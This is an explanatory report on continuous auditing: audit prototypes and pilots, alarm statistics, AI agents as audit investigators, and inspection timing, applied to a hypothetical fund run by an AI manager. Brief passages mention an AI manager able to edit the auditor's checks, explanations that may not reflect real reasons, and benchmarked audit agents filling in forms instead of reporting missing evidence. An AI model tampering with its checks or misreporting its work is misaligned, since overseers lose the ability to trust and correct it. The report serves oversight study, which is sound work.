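Vasarhelyi recommended four levels of alarm. Minor alarms concern faults in the audit software. Low-level operational alarms go to the managers who run the system. More serious ones go to the auditor and start what he calls an exception audit. The highest level warns both the auditors and top management of a crisis. He thought most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to set the threshold for each level, and would have to learn by using such a system.

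At AT&T, "continuous" auditing meant that tests auditors would normally have done once a year could run daily. The team tried its prototype on two very large financial systems, one of which was changing rapidly.

Deciding what to test proved harder than collecting the data. Knowledge of how the systems worked was scattered among manuals, charts, managers, users and auditors, and some people disliked putting it into equations. Auditors were used to working from a few days of data, and not all of them liked the idea of a continuous audit, though they began asking for more analytics once they saw trends over time. Vasarhelyi admits that there was "very little validation of the rules" the team built in, so an auditor who saw no alerts could not have been sure whether nothing was wrong or the rules were faulty.

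The prototype only read copies of reports. In a planned later stage, auditors would have placed modules inside the applications to follow individual transactions and perhaps interrupt them. Vasarhelyi warns that such modules can slow a system down and advises auditors to wait to add them until the system's owners are replacing major software anyway.

### The Siemens pilot

In the mid-2000s, the US internal IT audit department of Siemens, a German engineering group, piloted a separate *monitoring and control layer* for the large enterprise system that handled the company's purchasing, payments and accounts. The layer could read from the system but could not change anything in it. Alles, Brennan and colleagues describe the project in *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls*.

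As the title suggests, this layer checked controls instead of recalculating every transaction. In the example fund, it might read the order system's settings each night to confirm that the ownership limit was on, was still set to 10 percent, and could be changed only by authorised staff. All of these checks would pass on the day of the purchase, so the auditors would get no alarm. To find the breach, the layer would also have to read the fund's holdings and compare them with share counts from another source.

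The researchers tried to turn the procedures in Siemens's existing audit programme into rules a computer could apply. They concluded that people "grossly underestimated" how much of an auditor's work, including some judgment, could be formalised in this way. But many procedures mixed work that could be formalised with work that still needed an auditor, so the team had to redesign some of them to separate the two.

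If the same is true of the example fund, more of its yearly audit could run every day than its auditors might expect. For example, a computer could confirm that a valuer had signed off the price of a building, but an auditor would still have to decide whether the valuer's assumptions were reasonable. Siemens's procedures concerned business controls, though, so the pilot offers little evidence of how much of an audit of investment decisions could be automated.

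The pilot also showed that a single fault can set off many alarms. The team arranged alarms in a hierarchy and sent each to people based on their role. *Raising Red Flags* (Treasury & Risk, 2008) reports that by 2008 Siemens was using commercial software from ACL to flag exceptions between purchase and payment so that staff could correct them immediately.

### Inside the application or outside it

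Code inside the order system could flag a bad order before it reached a broker, but a layer outside the system has to wait for data. If that layer read the fund's holdings every ten minutes, it might find the breach only after the broker had bought the shares. The fund would then have to sell 200,000 of them, worth $10 million, to get back to its limit. The delay is tolerable for a breach of this kind, but it would matter more if the AI manager were making the same mistake in hundreds of companies at once.

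That speed creates extra work for the system. If a module took five milliseconds to check each of the fund's 200,000 daily transactions, it would need only about 17 minutes of computing time a day. But if 20,000 transactions arrived in the last minute of trading, checking them would take 100 seconds, and orders would queue unless several processors shared the work. An outside layer can fall behind without delaying trades. It can also, as Vasarhelyi suggests, read the backup copies a system already makes, which adds very little load.

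Auditors also have to consider who could tamper with the checks. The programmers who maintain the order system could change or disable a module inside it, by accident or on purpose, and they could read its thresholds. The AICPA task force recommended keeping an activity log of who did what to which data. No one, including the auditors, would have access to the entries about their own actions.

If an AI system wrote the fund's software, it would presumably need the same restriction. Giving the AI manager permission to edit the order system would also give it a way to edit the auditor's module.

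A layer outside the application is safer from this, because the auditors can keep its code on their own computers. Read-only access prevents mistakes in the auditors' software from changing the fund's records, but the auditors still depend on the fund for data, which may be false or incomplete. The task force noted that someone can alter a computer record without leaving a trace. The fund's auditors could reduce this risk by getting some data from outside sources, such as holdings from the custodian banks and trades from the brokers. An outside source would also have exposed the wrong share count. The auditors could connect an embedded module to an outside source too, but each order would have to wait for the lookup.

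If the fund bought a new order system, its auditors would have to rebuild or at least retest their embedded modules. A new version of the AI manager need not require this if the modules are in the order system that receives its instructions. The order system is probably the better place for them anyway, because it has an identifiable step at which it compares a holding with a limit, while a large neural network usually has no such line of code to which an auditor could attach a check.

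An outside layer can often keep working after a software change if the data format stays the same, but its standards may need to change. If a new version of the AI manager traded twice as often as the old one, its normal behaviour could trigger alarms that the auditors had set for the old version, and if it traded half as often, the old limits could miss real faults. In the example fund, which replaces its AI manager every three months, the auditors would have to review their standards four times a year, each time starting with little data on the new version.

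### How many organisations use it

Continuous auditing spread more slowly than its supporters expected. *Continuous Auditing and Continuous Monitoring Technology Implementation* (Gonzalez, Sharma and Galletta, 2012) reports a May 2011 survey of members of an accountants' association and compares their answers with three surveys by accounting firms.

| Survey | Fully in place | Partly in place | Planned | No plans |
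|---|---|---|---|---|
| PricewaterhouseCoopers, 2006 | 13% | 37% | 31% | 19% |
| KPMG, 2010 | 7% | 13% | 3% | 77% |
| Grant Thornton, 2011 | 33% (fully or partly) | – | 67% (planned or not) | – |
| Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011 | 21% | 22% | 16% | 40% |

The surveys covered different groups of people, so the drop between 2006 and 2010 does not show that companies were abandoning their systems. The 2011 figures are probably too high for companies in general. Only 210 of the questionnaire's 9,013 recipients gave usable answers, and the researchers had asked people to respond only if they knew about their company's current or planned use of the technology.

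Only 13 percent of the "continuous" systems in the 2011 survey ran in real time, while about 61 percent ran monthly or quarterly. With a quarterly check, the average transaction waits a month and a half to be checked. That may be reasonable for some risks. In *Continuous Auditing* (2015), the Institute of Internal Auditors advises basing the frequency on the risk, the business cycle and how closely management is already watching. It suggests, for instance, daily tests for duplicate payments but monthly tests for company purchase cards.

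Gonzalez and colleagues found that 76 percent of the companies with no plans for continuous auditing had not looked into it, 20 percent lacked the expertise and 17 percent lacked the money. Only 8 percent thought it would not benefit them much. Compact's *Continuous Auditing & Continuous Monitoring (CA/CM)* reports that a survey in Europe, the Middle East and Africa also found that low adoption was due to hesitation rather than a negative attitude.

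Recent surveys mostly ask about data analysis and AI, so they do not show directly how many organisations audit continuously. In the Internal Audit Foundation's *2025 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2025), 28 percent of internal audit heads reported high or advanced use of data analytics, and about four in ten said their departments used generative AI. A summary of the survey by the software company AuditBoard, also titled *2025 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2025), reports that 74 percent named continuous monitoring as an important skill for the future, which suggests that many still regarded it as something to learn.

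AI use has since become almost universal. *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026) reports that 90 percent of internal audit departments use AI and 77 percent include assessments of AI in their audit plans. A 2026 Gartner poll of 743 audit professionals put use at 93 percent. But respondents mostly used generative AI for isolated tasks, such as preparing for an audit or drafting its findings, according to *Most audit teams lack strategic adoption and application of AI* (Davison, 2026). Only 15 percent of teams had structured uses for AI, and 54 percent of audit heads were not measuring its value, according to *Most chief audit executives can't tell you what AI is worth yet* (Markovic, 2026). Drafting a report with AI may save an auditor time, but the checks behind the report can still happen only once a year.

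Limited funding may hold back anything more ambitious. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) reports that the share of audit heads who called their funding insufficient rose from 22 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. In the public sector, the share with a growing budget fell from 31 to 10 percent. A public fund would have to pay to build its checks before it saw any savings from them.

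### Why internal auditors took it up first

External auditors were involved in continuous auditing from early on. The AICPA task force wrote its chapter on audit techniques mainly for them. In 1999 the Canadian and American accounting institutes defined a continuous audit as one in which independent auditors issue written reports at almost the same time as the events they cover. Yet Gonzalez and colleagues found that organisations had adopted continuous auditing "almost exclusively" in internal audit.

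One likely reason is cost. Vasarhelyi expected a system like AT&T's to cost more at the start than a traditional audit, because auditors first have to learn in detail how the audited software works. Internal auditors can spread that cost over many years and use the results throughout the year. An external firm may have hundreds of clients with different systems, and any client could switch to another auditor.

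It is also unclear who would pay an external firm to do this. One paper in the *Continuous Auditing* collection argues that better technology alone will not make outside assurance continuous, and that demand will determine whether it happens. Investors who receive accounts once or a few times a year may have little use for a daily opinion on them. An external auditor must still gather evidence for the yearly opinion, so daily checks raise the total cost unless they replace some of that work.

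The same paper raises concerns about independence. If a client relied on its external auditor's software to catch errors, the auditor would in effect be running one of the controls it was supposed to judge. Internal auditors face a similar problem, but the IIA guidance allows them to build a test and then hand it over to management. They can then check whether management is using it properly.

A public audit office may be better placed than a private firm to audit continuously. It normally audits the same state bodies every year, does not have to win them as clients, and often has a legal right to their records. In Norway, the central bank's Supervisory Council could replace EY as the bank's auditor, but the National Audit Office would keep its role. If the office built a layer to read an AI-run fund's data, it could expect to use that layer long enough to justify the cost, though it would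 also need staff who understood the fund's software well enough to keep the checks up to date.

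## How a stream of data becomes an audit finding

### From a record to a finding

Auditors can collect a fund's records through a module inside its software or a layer outside it, but to find faults they must first decide what correct records would look like. The simplest way is to write a fixed rule, such as one requiring each trade to have exactly one payment. Suppose the example fund buys $40 million of shares and pays the broker twice. An automated check that matches payments to trades would raise an exception for the second payment.

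An investigator then has to find out whether anything is wrong. The second payment might belong to another purchase of the same size whose record arrived late. If it is a duplicate, the fund's managers recover the money, and the investigator looks for the cause. Perhaps a software update made the payment system resend any message that went unanswered for a minute. A search for other resent messages might turn up 11 more duplicates.

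The auditor now has enough for a finding, which normally covers the rule that applied, what happened, why it happened and what it cost. The automated check identified the rule and the event within seconds, but an investigator had to work out the cause and the cost, which may have taken several days. Managers then repair the payment system, and the auditor reruns the check to see whether the duplicates have stopped.

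Many faults break no fixed rule. Suppose the fund's fees to one broker average $100,000 a day, with a standard deviation of $10,000, and one day they reach $135,000. No rule sets the right amount, so the auditor compares the figure with a statistical expectation:

*z* = (observed − expected) ÷ standard deviation

Here *z* is 3.5. The check raises an exception when *z* passes a threshold the auditor chooses. If ordinary values follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 2 flags 4.6 percent of them and a threshold of 3 flags 0.27 percent. An auditor who watched 1,000 figures a day would get about 46 false alarms with the lower threshold and three with the higher one. But a fault that added $25,000 to the day's fees would set off an alarm 69 percent of the time with the lower threshold and 31 percent with the higher one. Financial data usually contain more extreme values than a normal distribution,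 so both thresholds would produce more false alarms than this.

### Continuity equations

An average of past fees doesn't reflect the fund's other activity. Fees should rise on a day when the fund trades twice as much, and an auditor who accounts for this can use a narrower threshold. *Continuity equations* model how linked business quantities, such as trading volume and fees, should move together over time. The name comes from physics, where such equations describe the flow of something that cannot appear or disappear, such as mass.

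Kogan, Alles and colleagues (2014) tested the idea in *Design and Evaluation of a Continuous Data Level Auditing System*. Their data covered daily purchasing from October 2003 to June 2004 at a large health care provider with hospitals, surgical centres and a regional warehouse. It included several hundred thousand records each for ordering, receiving and paying for goods.

The researchers first applied fixed rules, which picked out records with impossible quantities and deliveries that matched no order. They called these cases exceptions. They then added up the remaining records by day and used continuity equations to look for *anomalies*, which are days that break no rule but differ from what the model predicts. In the simplest form, deliveries depend on orders some days earlier, and payments depend on deliveries:

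deliveries on day *t* + *a* = constant + *b* × orders on day *t* + error

payments on day *t* + *c* = constant + *d* × deliveries on day *t* + error

Kogan and colleagues compared several ways to estimate such relationships. In a *simultaneous equation model*, the researcher decides in advance which quantities affect which, as above. A *vector autoregression* lets each quantity depend on past values of all the others, so the data determine which delays matter. They also tried ordinary linear regression and a Bayesian vector autoregression, which keeps coefficients small unless the data strongly support larger ones.

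To measure detection, they planted errors of different sizes in data the models had not yet seen, then counted the errors each model missed and the normal days it flagged. No model was best on every measure. Large errors were much easier to detect than small ones, which were hard to distinguish from normal variation in hospital purchasing. Widening the range that counted as normal reduced false alarms, but the models missed more errors.

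They also simulated an auditor who investigated each anomaly and corrected any error before the model made its next prediction. This improved detection, because uncorrected errors stay in the data the model uses for later predictions.

The example fund's payments for shares show how this happens. Suppose 60 percent of its purchases, by value, settle after one day and 40 percent after two. If it buys $3 billion of shares on Monday and $2 billion on Tuesday, the expected payments on Wednesday are:

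0.6 × $2 billion + 0.4 × $3 billion = $2.4 billion

If the prediction error has a standard deviation of $50 million, a threshold of 2 allows payments from $2.3 billion to $2.5 billion. Payments of $2.25 billion would raise an alarm. The $40 million duplicate payment would not, so the auditors would still need the fixed rule to find it.

Suppose the fund's records count a $1 billion purchase on Tuesday twice. The model then predicts payments of $3 billion on Wednesday, and when the fund correctly pays $2.4 billion, the auditor gets a false alarm for a $600 million shortfall. If the fund also paid $600 million to the wrong people that day, the total would match the prediction and the auditor would get no alarm. Correcting Tuesday's figure on Tuesday evening would prevent both the false alarm and the missed one.

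The benefit in the study is probably an upper limit, because the simulated auditor corrected every error the model flagged, immediately and without mistakes. Real investigators would fall behind if they had too many alarms. The data also came from one company's purchasing. Similar equations should work for an investment fund's payments, which follow its trades quite closely, but the fund's decisions to buy and sell have no such fixed relationship to each other.

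### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 2 of the example fund's 200,000 daily transactions are truly faulty. An automated check detects 90 percent of faulty transactions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of sound ones. On an average day, it flags:

2 × 0.9 = 1.8 faulty transactions

199,998 × 0.001 ≈ 200 sound transactions

Only 1.8 of about 202 alarms are real, or 0.9 percent. The check is right about 99.9 percent of sound transactions, but there are 100,000 times as many of them as faulty ones. Statisticians call this the *base-rate problem*. In general, if a share *p* of transactions is faulty, the detection rate is *d* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of alarms that are real is:

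*pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If each alarm took half an hour to investigate, the fund would need 13 or 14 people to keep up. Over a year they would clear about 50,000 false alarms and find 450 faults, while the check would miss another 50. Because only about one alarm in 112 would be a real fault, they may also start to dismiss alarms without looking properly.

A more accurate check, with a false-alarm rate of 0.001 percent, would raise two false alarms a day, and nearly half of all its alarms would be real. But auditors often cannot lower the false-alarm rate that far without missing more faults, so they look for ways to make better use of the alarms they have.

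One way is to rank alarms and investigate only the most serious. Suppose the fund investigates the top 20 each day, and these include 70 percent of the alarms caused by real faults. Two people could do the work, but the fund would miss 0.74 faults a day instead of 0.2. The result depends on how the auditors rank alarms. If they multiply the chance of a fault by the amount of money involved, a $10 million payment with a 2 percent chance of being wrong ranks far above a $50,000 payment with a 30 percent chance. Alarms about someone who repeatedly stole small amounts would stay near the bottom of the list. The auditors could also investigate a few low-ranked alarms at random to guard against this.

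Auditors can also combine two different checks and investigate only the transactions that both flag. Suppose the second check has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first. If their errors are independent, both will flag only one in a million sound transactions, or 0.2 a day. However, their errors may overlap, since both could flag an unusual but legitimate trade. If that happened with a tenth of the first check's false alarms, auditors would have 20 false alarms a day to investigate.

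| Method | Alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share that are real | Faults missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 202 | 1.8 | 0.9% | 0.2 |
| One check, top 20 alarms only | 20 | 1.26 | 6.3% | 0.74 |
| Both checks agree, independent mistakes | 1.8 | 1.62 | 89% | 0.38 |
| Both checks agree, a tenth of false alarms shared | 21.6 | 1.62 | 7.5% | 0.38 |
| Either check raises an alarm, independent mistakes | 402 | 1.98 | 0.5% | 0.02 |

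Requiring both checks to agree nearly doubles missed faults, from 50 to 95 a year. This may be acceptable for small bookkeeping errors but not for breaches of the mandate, for which auditors might prefer to investigate an alarm from either check. They can also group alarms that seem to have the same cause. If a late price feed sets off 150 alarms, one investigation may explain them all, though a real fault could be hidden among them.

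Auditors can also learn from the number of alarms. If false alarms occur independently, their daily number has a standard deviation of about 14, the square root of 200. Suppose a new version of the AI manager causes 60 extra faulty transactions a day. The check would flag 54 of them, raising the daily number of alarms by almost four standard deviations, so the auditors could suspect a problem before investigating any alarms. More than a fifth of all alarms would then be real. In practice, false alarms tend to come in clusters, for instance when an index changes, so the increase would have to be larger to stand out.

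The detection rate is hard to measure. If the check misses one fault every five days, the auditors would have to review about a million unflagged transactions to find it. They can estimate the rate with less work by planting faults, as Kogan and colleagues did, but planted faults will resemble those that someone has already thought of.

### What to watch besides transactions

Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022) connected continuous auditing with the auditing of AI in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*. They defined the combination as a nearly real-time electronic system that automatically audits an AI system against relevant norms and standards. They argued that a periodic audit is a snapshot, and that a system that passes one day may fail later if it keeps learning, though they noted that many AI systems change only when someone updates them.

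Minkkinen and colleagues reviewed published tools and frameworks for auditing AI, including IBM's AI Fairness 360, a software toolkit for finding bias, and found few that were directly suitable for continuous use. Many covered only one sector or one kind of problem. They also pointed out that auditors must turn a principle into a specific standard before a computer can check compliance continuously. For a fund, "invest responsibly" would have to become something like a list of companies the AI manager may not invest in.

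An auditor who watched only the example fund's transactions would see what its AI manager did, but might not know what caused a change in its behaviour. The auditor would also need to check at least four other things regularly.

The *model version* identifies which system made a decision. If the fund keeps the model on its own computers, the auditor can check its files each night by calculating a digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters them. If a supplier runs the model, the auditor may have to rely on the supplier to say which version it is. The auditor could then give the model the same few hundred invented investment cases every night and compare its answers with earlier ones. Some answers may vary by chance, so the auditor would first have to measure how much they normally vary. These checks can also help the auditor notice when an older finding's assumptions no longer hold,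 which is when Brundage and colleagues want the finding to lapse.

*Changed inputs* can alter decisions even when the model stays the same. One common measure is the *population stability index*, which banks use to check whether loan applicants still resemble those on whom they based a credit model. The auditor sorts the input into groups and adds up the following for each group:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

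Suppose a supplier used to label 20 percent of company news as good, 60 percent as neutral and 20 percent as bad, and now labels 35 percent as good, 50 percent as neutral and 15 percent as bad. The population stability index for this change is about 0.12. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.1 deserves a look and anything above 0.25 is a large change. The investigator would still have to find out whether the news had improved or the supplier had changed how it labels news.

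For assets without a market price, the important inputs are assumptions. *When Monitoring Becomes Control* (Suzuki, 2026) lists logs of changed parameters and assumptions among the tools for continuous auditing. If an AI manager estimated the value of a building, such a log might show that it had raised its forecast of rents just before the year-end valuation. People's instructions to an AI manager are also inputs, and rewording them could presumably change its behaviour as much as a new version would.

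The *limits in force* are the values set in the software, which may differ from those in the mandate. A control layer like the one Siemens piloted could read them every night, but it would not detect that someone had switched a limit off for an hour at midday. The auditors would therefore also need a log of every change.

*Stated reasons* are the explanations an AI manager gives for its decisions. A computer could check some of them against the data. If the AI manager wrote that it sold a company's shares because of poor quarterly results, the auditor could confirm that the results were poor and that the AI manager had received them before the sale, but this would not prove that they caused the sale. A plausible reason can be untrue, as when TikTok told some users that it had chosen videos because of comments they had never made. The auditor could test the reason better by rerunning the decision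 with better results to see whether the AI manager still sold. Even this test can mislead if the AI manager had several reasons that were each enough to make it sell.

All these checks would raise false alarms of their own, so the fund would need still more investigators unless software could do some of their work.

### AI agents as investigators

Public auditors are beginning to use AI for this kind of work. Heyaca and Pallotta consulted 15 institutions in 14 countries and the EU for *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*. They found adoption was still at an early stage, though experiments were spreading to areas such as anomaly detection and document processing.

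*A novel digital audit workforce* (June 2025), an article from the Swiss Federal Audit Office, describes how AI agents could help collect evidence and widen what an audit covers. The office also audits the government's use of AI, and its *Guide to the Audit of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Administration* (2026) groups the risks under trustworthiness, cost-effectiveness and skills.

In *Building a Future Digital Audit Workforce*, Willig and Schreyer (2026), who both work at the Swiss office, explain how such an agent could work. Auditors already have software that extracts accounting entries, tests them against rules and looks for unusual patterns, but a person normally has to choose and run each tool. Willig and Schreyer propose that the auditor approve a set of tools and give the agent a task, such as finding suspicious entries from one quarter. The agent would connect to the tools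 through a standard interface, the Model Context Protocol, and run them in a suitable order. The office would log each use of a tool so that another auditor could follow what the agent had done.

In their illustration, which uses invented figures, the agent extracts 15,420 entries, finds 127 anomalies and ranks 23 as high-risk. The auditor then examines those 23 and decides what they mean. The pair describe the office's actual work only as "early experiments". They recommend starting with a single tool and giving agents only the access they need.

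At the same proportions, the example fund's 200,000 daily transactions would produce about 1,650 anomalies and 300 high-risk entries every day. If agents only sorted and ranked entries, the fund's investigators would still have more work than they could do. To reduce the shortage of investigators, agents would have to investigate alarms and dismiss the false ones.

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven AI models on roughly this kind of work. Each of the 45 main tasks gave an agent records from an invented company and a spreadsheet of audit procedures to complete. Licensed auditors prepared or reviewed the answers, and an attempt passed only if the agent met every applicable criterion, about ten on average. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, met 96 percent of the criteria but passed only 69 percent of attempts. It passed all eight attempts on 44 percent of the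 tasks.

Opus 5.5 took 11 minutes and cost $3.30 per attempt, while auditors estimated that the tasks would take a person two to twelve hours. At that price, an agent could investigate all 202 of the example fund's daily alarms for less than $700. But these figures exclude the time a senior auditor needs to review and correct the work. The invented companies were manufacturers and staffing firms, so performance on a fund's records might differ. Later models may also do better.

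Some of the agents' mistakes would be serious in an investigation. Huang and colleagues found that agents sometimes checked only the most obvious document before concluding that the evidence did not exist. They also accepted a company's own list of payments received when they should have used a bank statement. When information was missing, some filled in the form with whatever they had instead of reporting that they could not do the test. An investigator who made these mistakes might clear a false record because another record from the same source agreed with it.

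Suppose, optimistically, that an agent dismissed 95 percent of the example fund's false alarms and 10 percent of the real ones. That would leave about 12 alarms a day, 1.6 of them real, which one person could investigate in six hours. The fund would miss 0.38 faults a day, the same number as if it required two checks to agree.

Someone would also have to check the agent. If a person reviewed 10 of its 190 daily dismissals at random, they would find a wrongly dismissed fault only about once every five months. Planting known faults among the alarms would measure the agent's accuracy much faster. Another agent could also review its work. When Huang and colleagues had Opus 5.5 review and correct spreadsheets, the share that passed rose from 29 to 62 percent, but more than a third still had mistakes. An agent built on the same model as the AI manager might overlook the same things, so a fund's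 auditors would do better to use a different model.

People may not catch AI auditing agents' mistakes. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people looked for harmful behaviour in an AI shopping assistant, with and without help from AI agents. With help, they tried a wider range of approaches, and their success rate rose from 4.0 to 14.2 percent. But they often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with few changes. Specialists interviewed for the study said the agents themselves needed evaluation and maintenance.

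Agents could therefore remove much of the shortage in the first round of investigation, where most of the work is clearing false alarms. They would do less to relieve the shortage of people who can establish why a fault happened and defend a finding that management disputes. Willig and Schreyer (2026), in *Preparing for a Digital Audit Workforce*, cite an estimate by the four largest accounting firms that agents will contribute 20 to 30 percent of a typical financial audit by 2029. Even if they are right, people would still do most of the audit. Sweden's audit office is more cautious. Gellerbrant Hagberg (2026), in *From Mystery to Practice*, complains that people tend to confuse practical uses of AI with more visionary ideas such as autonomous agents.

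### Counting the benefit twice

To decide how much testing they need, auditors use the *audit risk model*:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

*Audit risk* is the chance that the accounts contain a material error and the auditor fails to find it. *Inherent risk* is the chance that such an error arises, leaving aside the organisation's controls. *Control risk* is the chance that those controls fail to prevent or correct it, and *detection risk* is the chance that the auditor's own tests miss it.

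Suppose the example fund's auditor puts inherent risk at 80 percent and control risk at 50 percent, and wants an audit risk of no more than 5 percent. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5 percent. If the fund's controls were worse, the auditor would have to test more to lower detection risk further. The percentages are judgments, and many auditors use only "high", "medium" and "low", but the reasoning is the same.

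In the model, inherent and control risk are facts about the organisation, which the auditor assesses but does not change. Suzuki, of Waseda University in Japan, argues that continuous auditing can change them. Better evidence lowers detection risk, but if exceptions also go to managers who fix the faults, the organisation's controls improve and control risk falls. People who know that a check exists may also behave differently, which can lower inherent risk, though Suzuki expects this effect to be weaker and slower.

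He describes the controls with a simple equation:

*k*ₜ₊₁ = *Fk*ₜ + *Gm*ₜ + random change

Here *k* is the state of the controls, *m* is the monitoring in use, *F* describes how controls carry over from one period to the next, and *G* describes how monitoring affects them. If auditors copy the fund's records and analyse them without telling anyone, *G* is zero and only detection risk changes. If *G* is not zero, monitoring may affect control risk immediately or after a delay. Suzuki proves that, within his model, control risk depends on past monitoring if and only if monitoring can change the parts of *k* that affect control risk.

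The danger is that an auditor counts the improvement in controls twice. Suppose continuous auditing halves the example fund's detection risk, from 12.5 to 6.25 percent, and better controls reduce control risk by 30 percent, from 50 to 35 percent. Audit risk is then:

0.8 × 0.35 × 0.0625 = 1.75%

If the auditor also reduced detection risk by 30 percent because "continuous auditing has improved the controls", the calculated risk would be about 1.2 percent, which is 30 percent too low. An auditor who then cut back on other tests until the calculated risk returned to 5 percent would be accepting an actual risk of about 7.1 percent. Suzuki recommends that auditors record which of the three risks each tool affects, and why.

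Suzuki's argument is theoretical, and he offers no data on how large the effect on controls is or how often auditors make this mistake. His equation assumes that monitoring affects controls linearly, so it leaves out thresholds, such as when managers ignore exceptions until there are too many. He acknowledges that people may learn to evade a check, which could cancel its effect on their behaviour.

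Multiplying the three risks could also be misleading if a fund's AI manager wrote the software for its own controls, because one misunderstanding of the mandate could cause both a bad trade and a limit that fails to block it. An auditor who put inherent and control risk at 50 percent each might expect a bad trade to get past the controls 25 percent of the time. If the same misunderstanding always caused both failures, the true figure would be 50 percent.

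To measure the separate effects, the auditors would probably have to introduce a new check in different parts of the fund at different times and compare those parts. They could also try running the check silently for three months and then sending its exceptions to managers for the next three. A fall in faults would suggest that the controls had improved, but the auditors could hardly keep quiet about real losses for that long.

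## Fixed dates, random dates or constant checking

Investigating exceptions, questioning managers and judging whether a fund invests sensibly all take people's time, so auditors have to choose when to do this work. They can come on dates everyone knows in advance, as yearly auditors do, or at random. Economists have mostly studied this choice in people and firms, so applying their findings to an AI manager is an inference.

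### Two reasons to inspect

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose product is of high or low quality. The firm can work to keep quality high, but the work is costly and outsiders cannot see it. Quality sometimes falls however hard the firm works. The firm's income depends on its reputation, which is the probability the public assigns to its quality being high. A regulator can pay for an inspection that reveals the true quality to everyone, and it commits in advance to a policy on when to inspect.

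Inspections give the regulator information it can act on, and they give the firm a reason to work, because a bad result would damage its reputation. In one of the paper's examples, which resembles an investment fund, a company's headquarters divides money among its divisions, and each division's manager wants a bigger budget. Headquarters gives more to the divisions it thinks are productive, so inspections help it allocate money well and motivate the managers.

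If the regulator only wants information, fixed dates are best. Just after an inspection it knows the quality, so another inspection would add little. Its uncertainty then grows, quickly at first and more slowly later. In a version of the model where quality can take any value, the uncertainty *t* years after an inspection, as a share of its maximum, is:

1 − e^(−2λ*t*)

Here λ is the speed at which quality changes. If λ is 1 per year, uncertainty reaches 15 percent of its maximum after one month, 63 percent after six months and 86 percent after a year. A random inspection might come after a month, when there is little to learn, or not until two years have passed.

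If the regulator only wants to motivate the firm, random inspections with a constant *hazard rate* are best. The hazard rate is the chance of an inspection in the next short interval, given that none has come yet. With an average of four inspections a year, a given quarter passes without one 37 percent of the time, but the chance of one in the next month is always about 28 percent (1 − e^(−4/12)), whether the last was yesterday or six months ago. The firm therefore can't relax after each inspection and tidy up shortly before the next, as it could with fixed dates.

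Varas and colleagues show that the firm will make a full effort if this condition holds at every moment:

E[e^(−(*r* + λ)*T*)] ≥ *k*(*r* + λ)/λ

*T* is the time until the next inspection, *r* is the rate at which the firm discounts future income, *k* is the cost of effort, and E means the average over all possible dates. A distant inspection motivates the firm less, because later income is worth less to it and because quality may change again before the inspector comes. With fixed dates, the condition is therefore hardest to meet just after an inspection. The regulator has to schedule inspections close enough together to motivate the firm at that point, which gives the firm more incentive than it needs as the next inspection approaches. Random inspections with a constant hazard rate provide just enough incentive at all times.

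The table uses values from one of their numerical examples (*r* = 0.1, λ = 1 and *k* = 0.5) and treats the unit of time as a year.

| Policy | When inspections happen | Average number a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Every 6.5 months | 1.84 |
| Random | 10.6 percent chance each month | 1.34 |
| Mixed | None for two months, then a 24 percent chance of one on a set date, then random as above | 1.37 |

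The random policy needs 27 percent fewer inspections than the fixed one. The mixed policy is best in the example, where the regulator values information as well as incentives. It needs only slightly more inspections than the random policy and avoids inspecting too early to learn anything useful.

Cheap inspections favour fixed dates, because the regulator would inspect often enough for information alone to give the firm sufficient incentive to put in effort. Expensive inspections and costly effort favour random dates. For the example fund, a program that checks ownership limits costs almost nothing to run, so it can run at fixed times seconds apart, which amounts to constant checking. A specialist review of how the AI manager values buildings would cost far more, so its timing matters. Whether inspections are cheap enough for fixed dates also depends on how fast quality changes. Varas and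 colleagues show that random dates are best again if quality changes faster and faster while inspections become cheaper only in proportion.

### Who keeps the inspector to a random schedule

Random dates work only if the manager believes that the inspections will happen. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends a game by the mathematician Melvin Dresher, in which an inspector has fewer visits than periods to cover. The other side can count the visits and may break the rules once.

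Suppose an auditor has one visit to use over two quarters. A fund manager gains $1 million from a breach that nobody catches and loses $1 million from one that the auditor catches. If the auditor always comes in the same quarter, the manager breaks the rules in the other and gains $1 million. The auditor's best plan is to come in the first quarter with a probability of one third and otherwise in the second, which cuts the manager's expected gain to about $333,000. The gain does not fall to zero because the manager can break the rules without being caught once the auditor has used the only visit. Visits at a constant hazard rate avoid this weakness, since another visit is always possible.

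An auditor may also be tempted to skip visits, because an inspection that will probably find nothing wrong still costs money. Achim and Knoepfle (2024) find in *Relational enforcement* that predictable dates are best when an inspector cannot make a binding promise to inspect. If the inspector misses a known date, the firm notices and stops complying, so the inspector has a strong reason to turn up. A missed random inspection is much harder to notice, because with an average of four a year, more than a third of quarters would pass without a visit even if the auditor skipped none.

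Random dates would cost less than fixed ones if the inspector could commit to them. Achim and Knoepfle suggest having different people plan and carry out inspections, or combining random sampling with publicly verifiable records. For a public fund, one office could secretly draw the dates at the start of the year, and the auditors could publish that list at the end of the year alongside the dates of their actual visits.

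In Achim and Knoepfle's model, an inspection shows only whether the firm is complying on that day. As breaches get shorter, the inspector has to come more often, and the cost of enforcing the rules on fixed dates grows without limit. But an auditor with complete logs can visit in December and find a breach that lasted an hour in March. Surprise visits would therefore matter most for checking what logs leave out, such as how staff react to an alarm.

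### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

If an inspection uncovers past neglect as well as the present state, the best timing depends on the job. According to related work summarised by Achim and Knoepfle, fixed dates are best when the job is to achieve a breakthrough, as an entrepreneur tries to do, and random dates are best when the job is to avoid a breakdown, as when a bank manages its risks.

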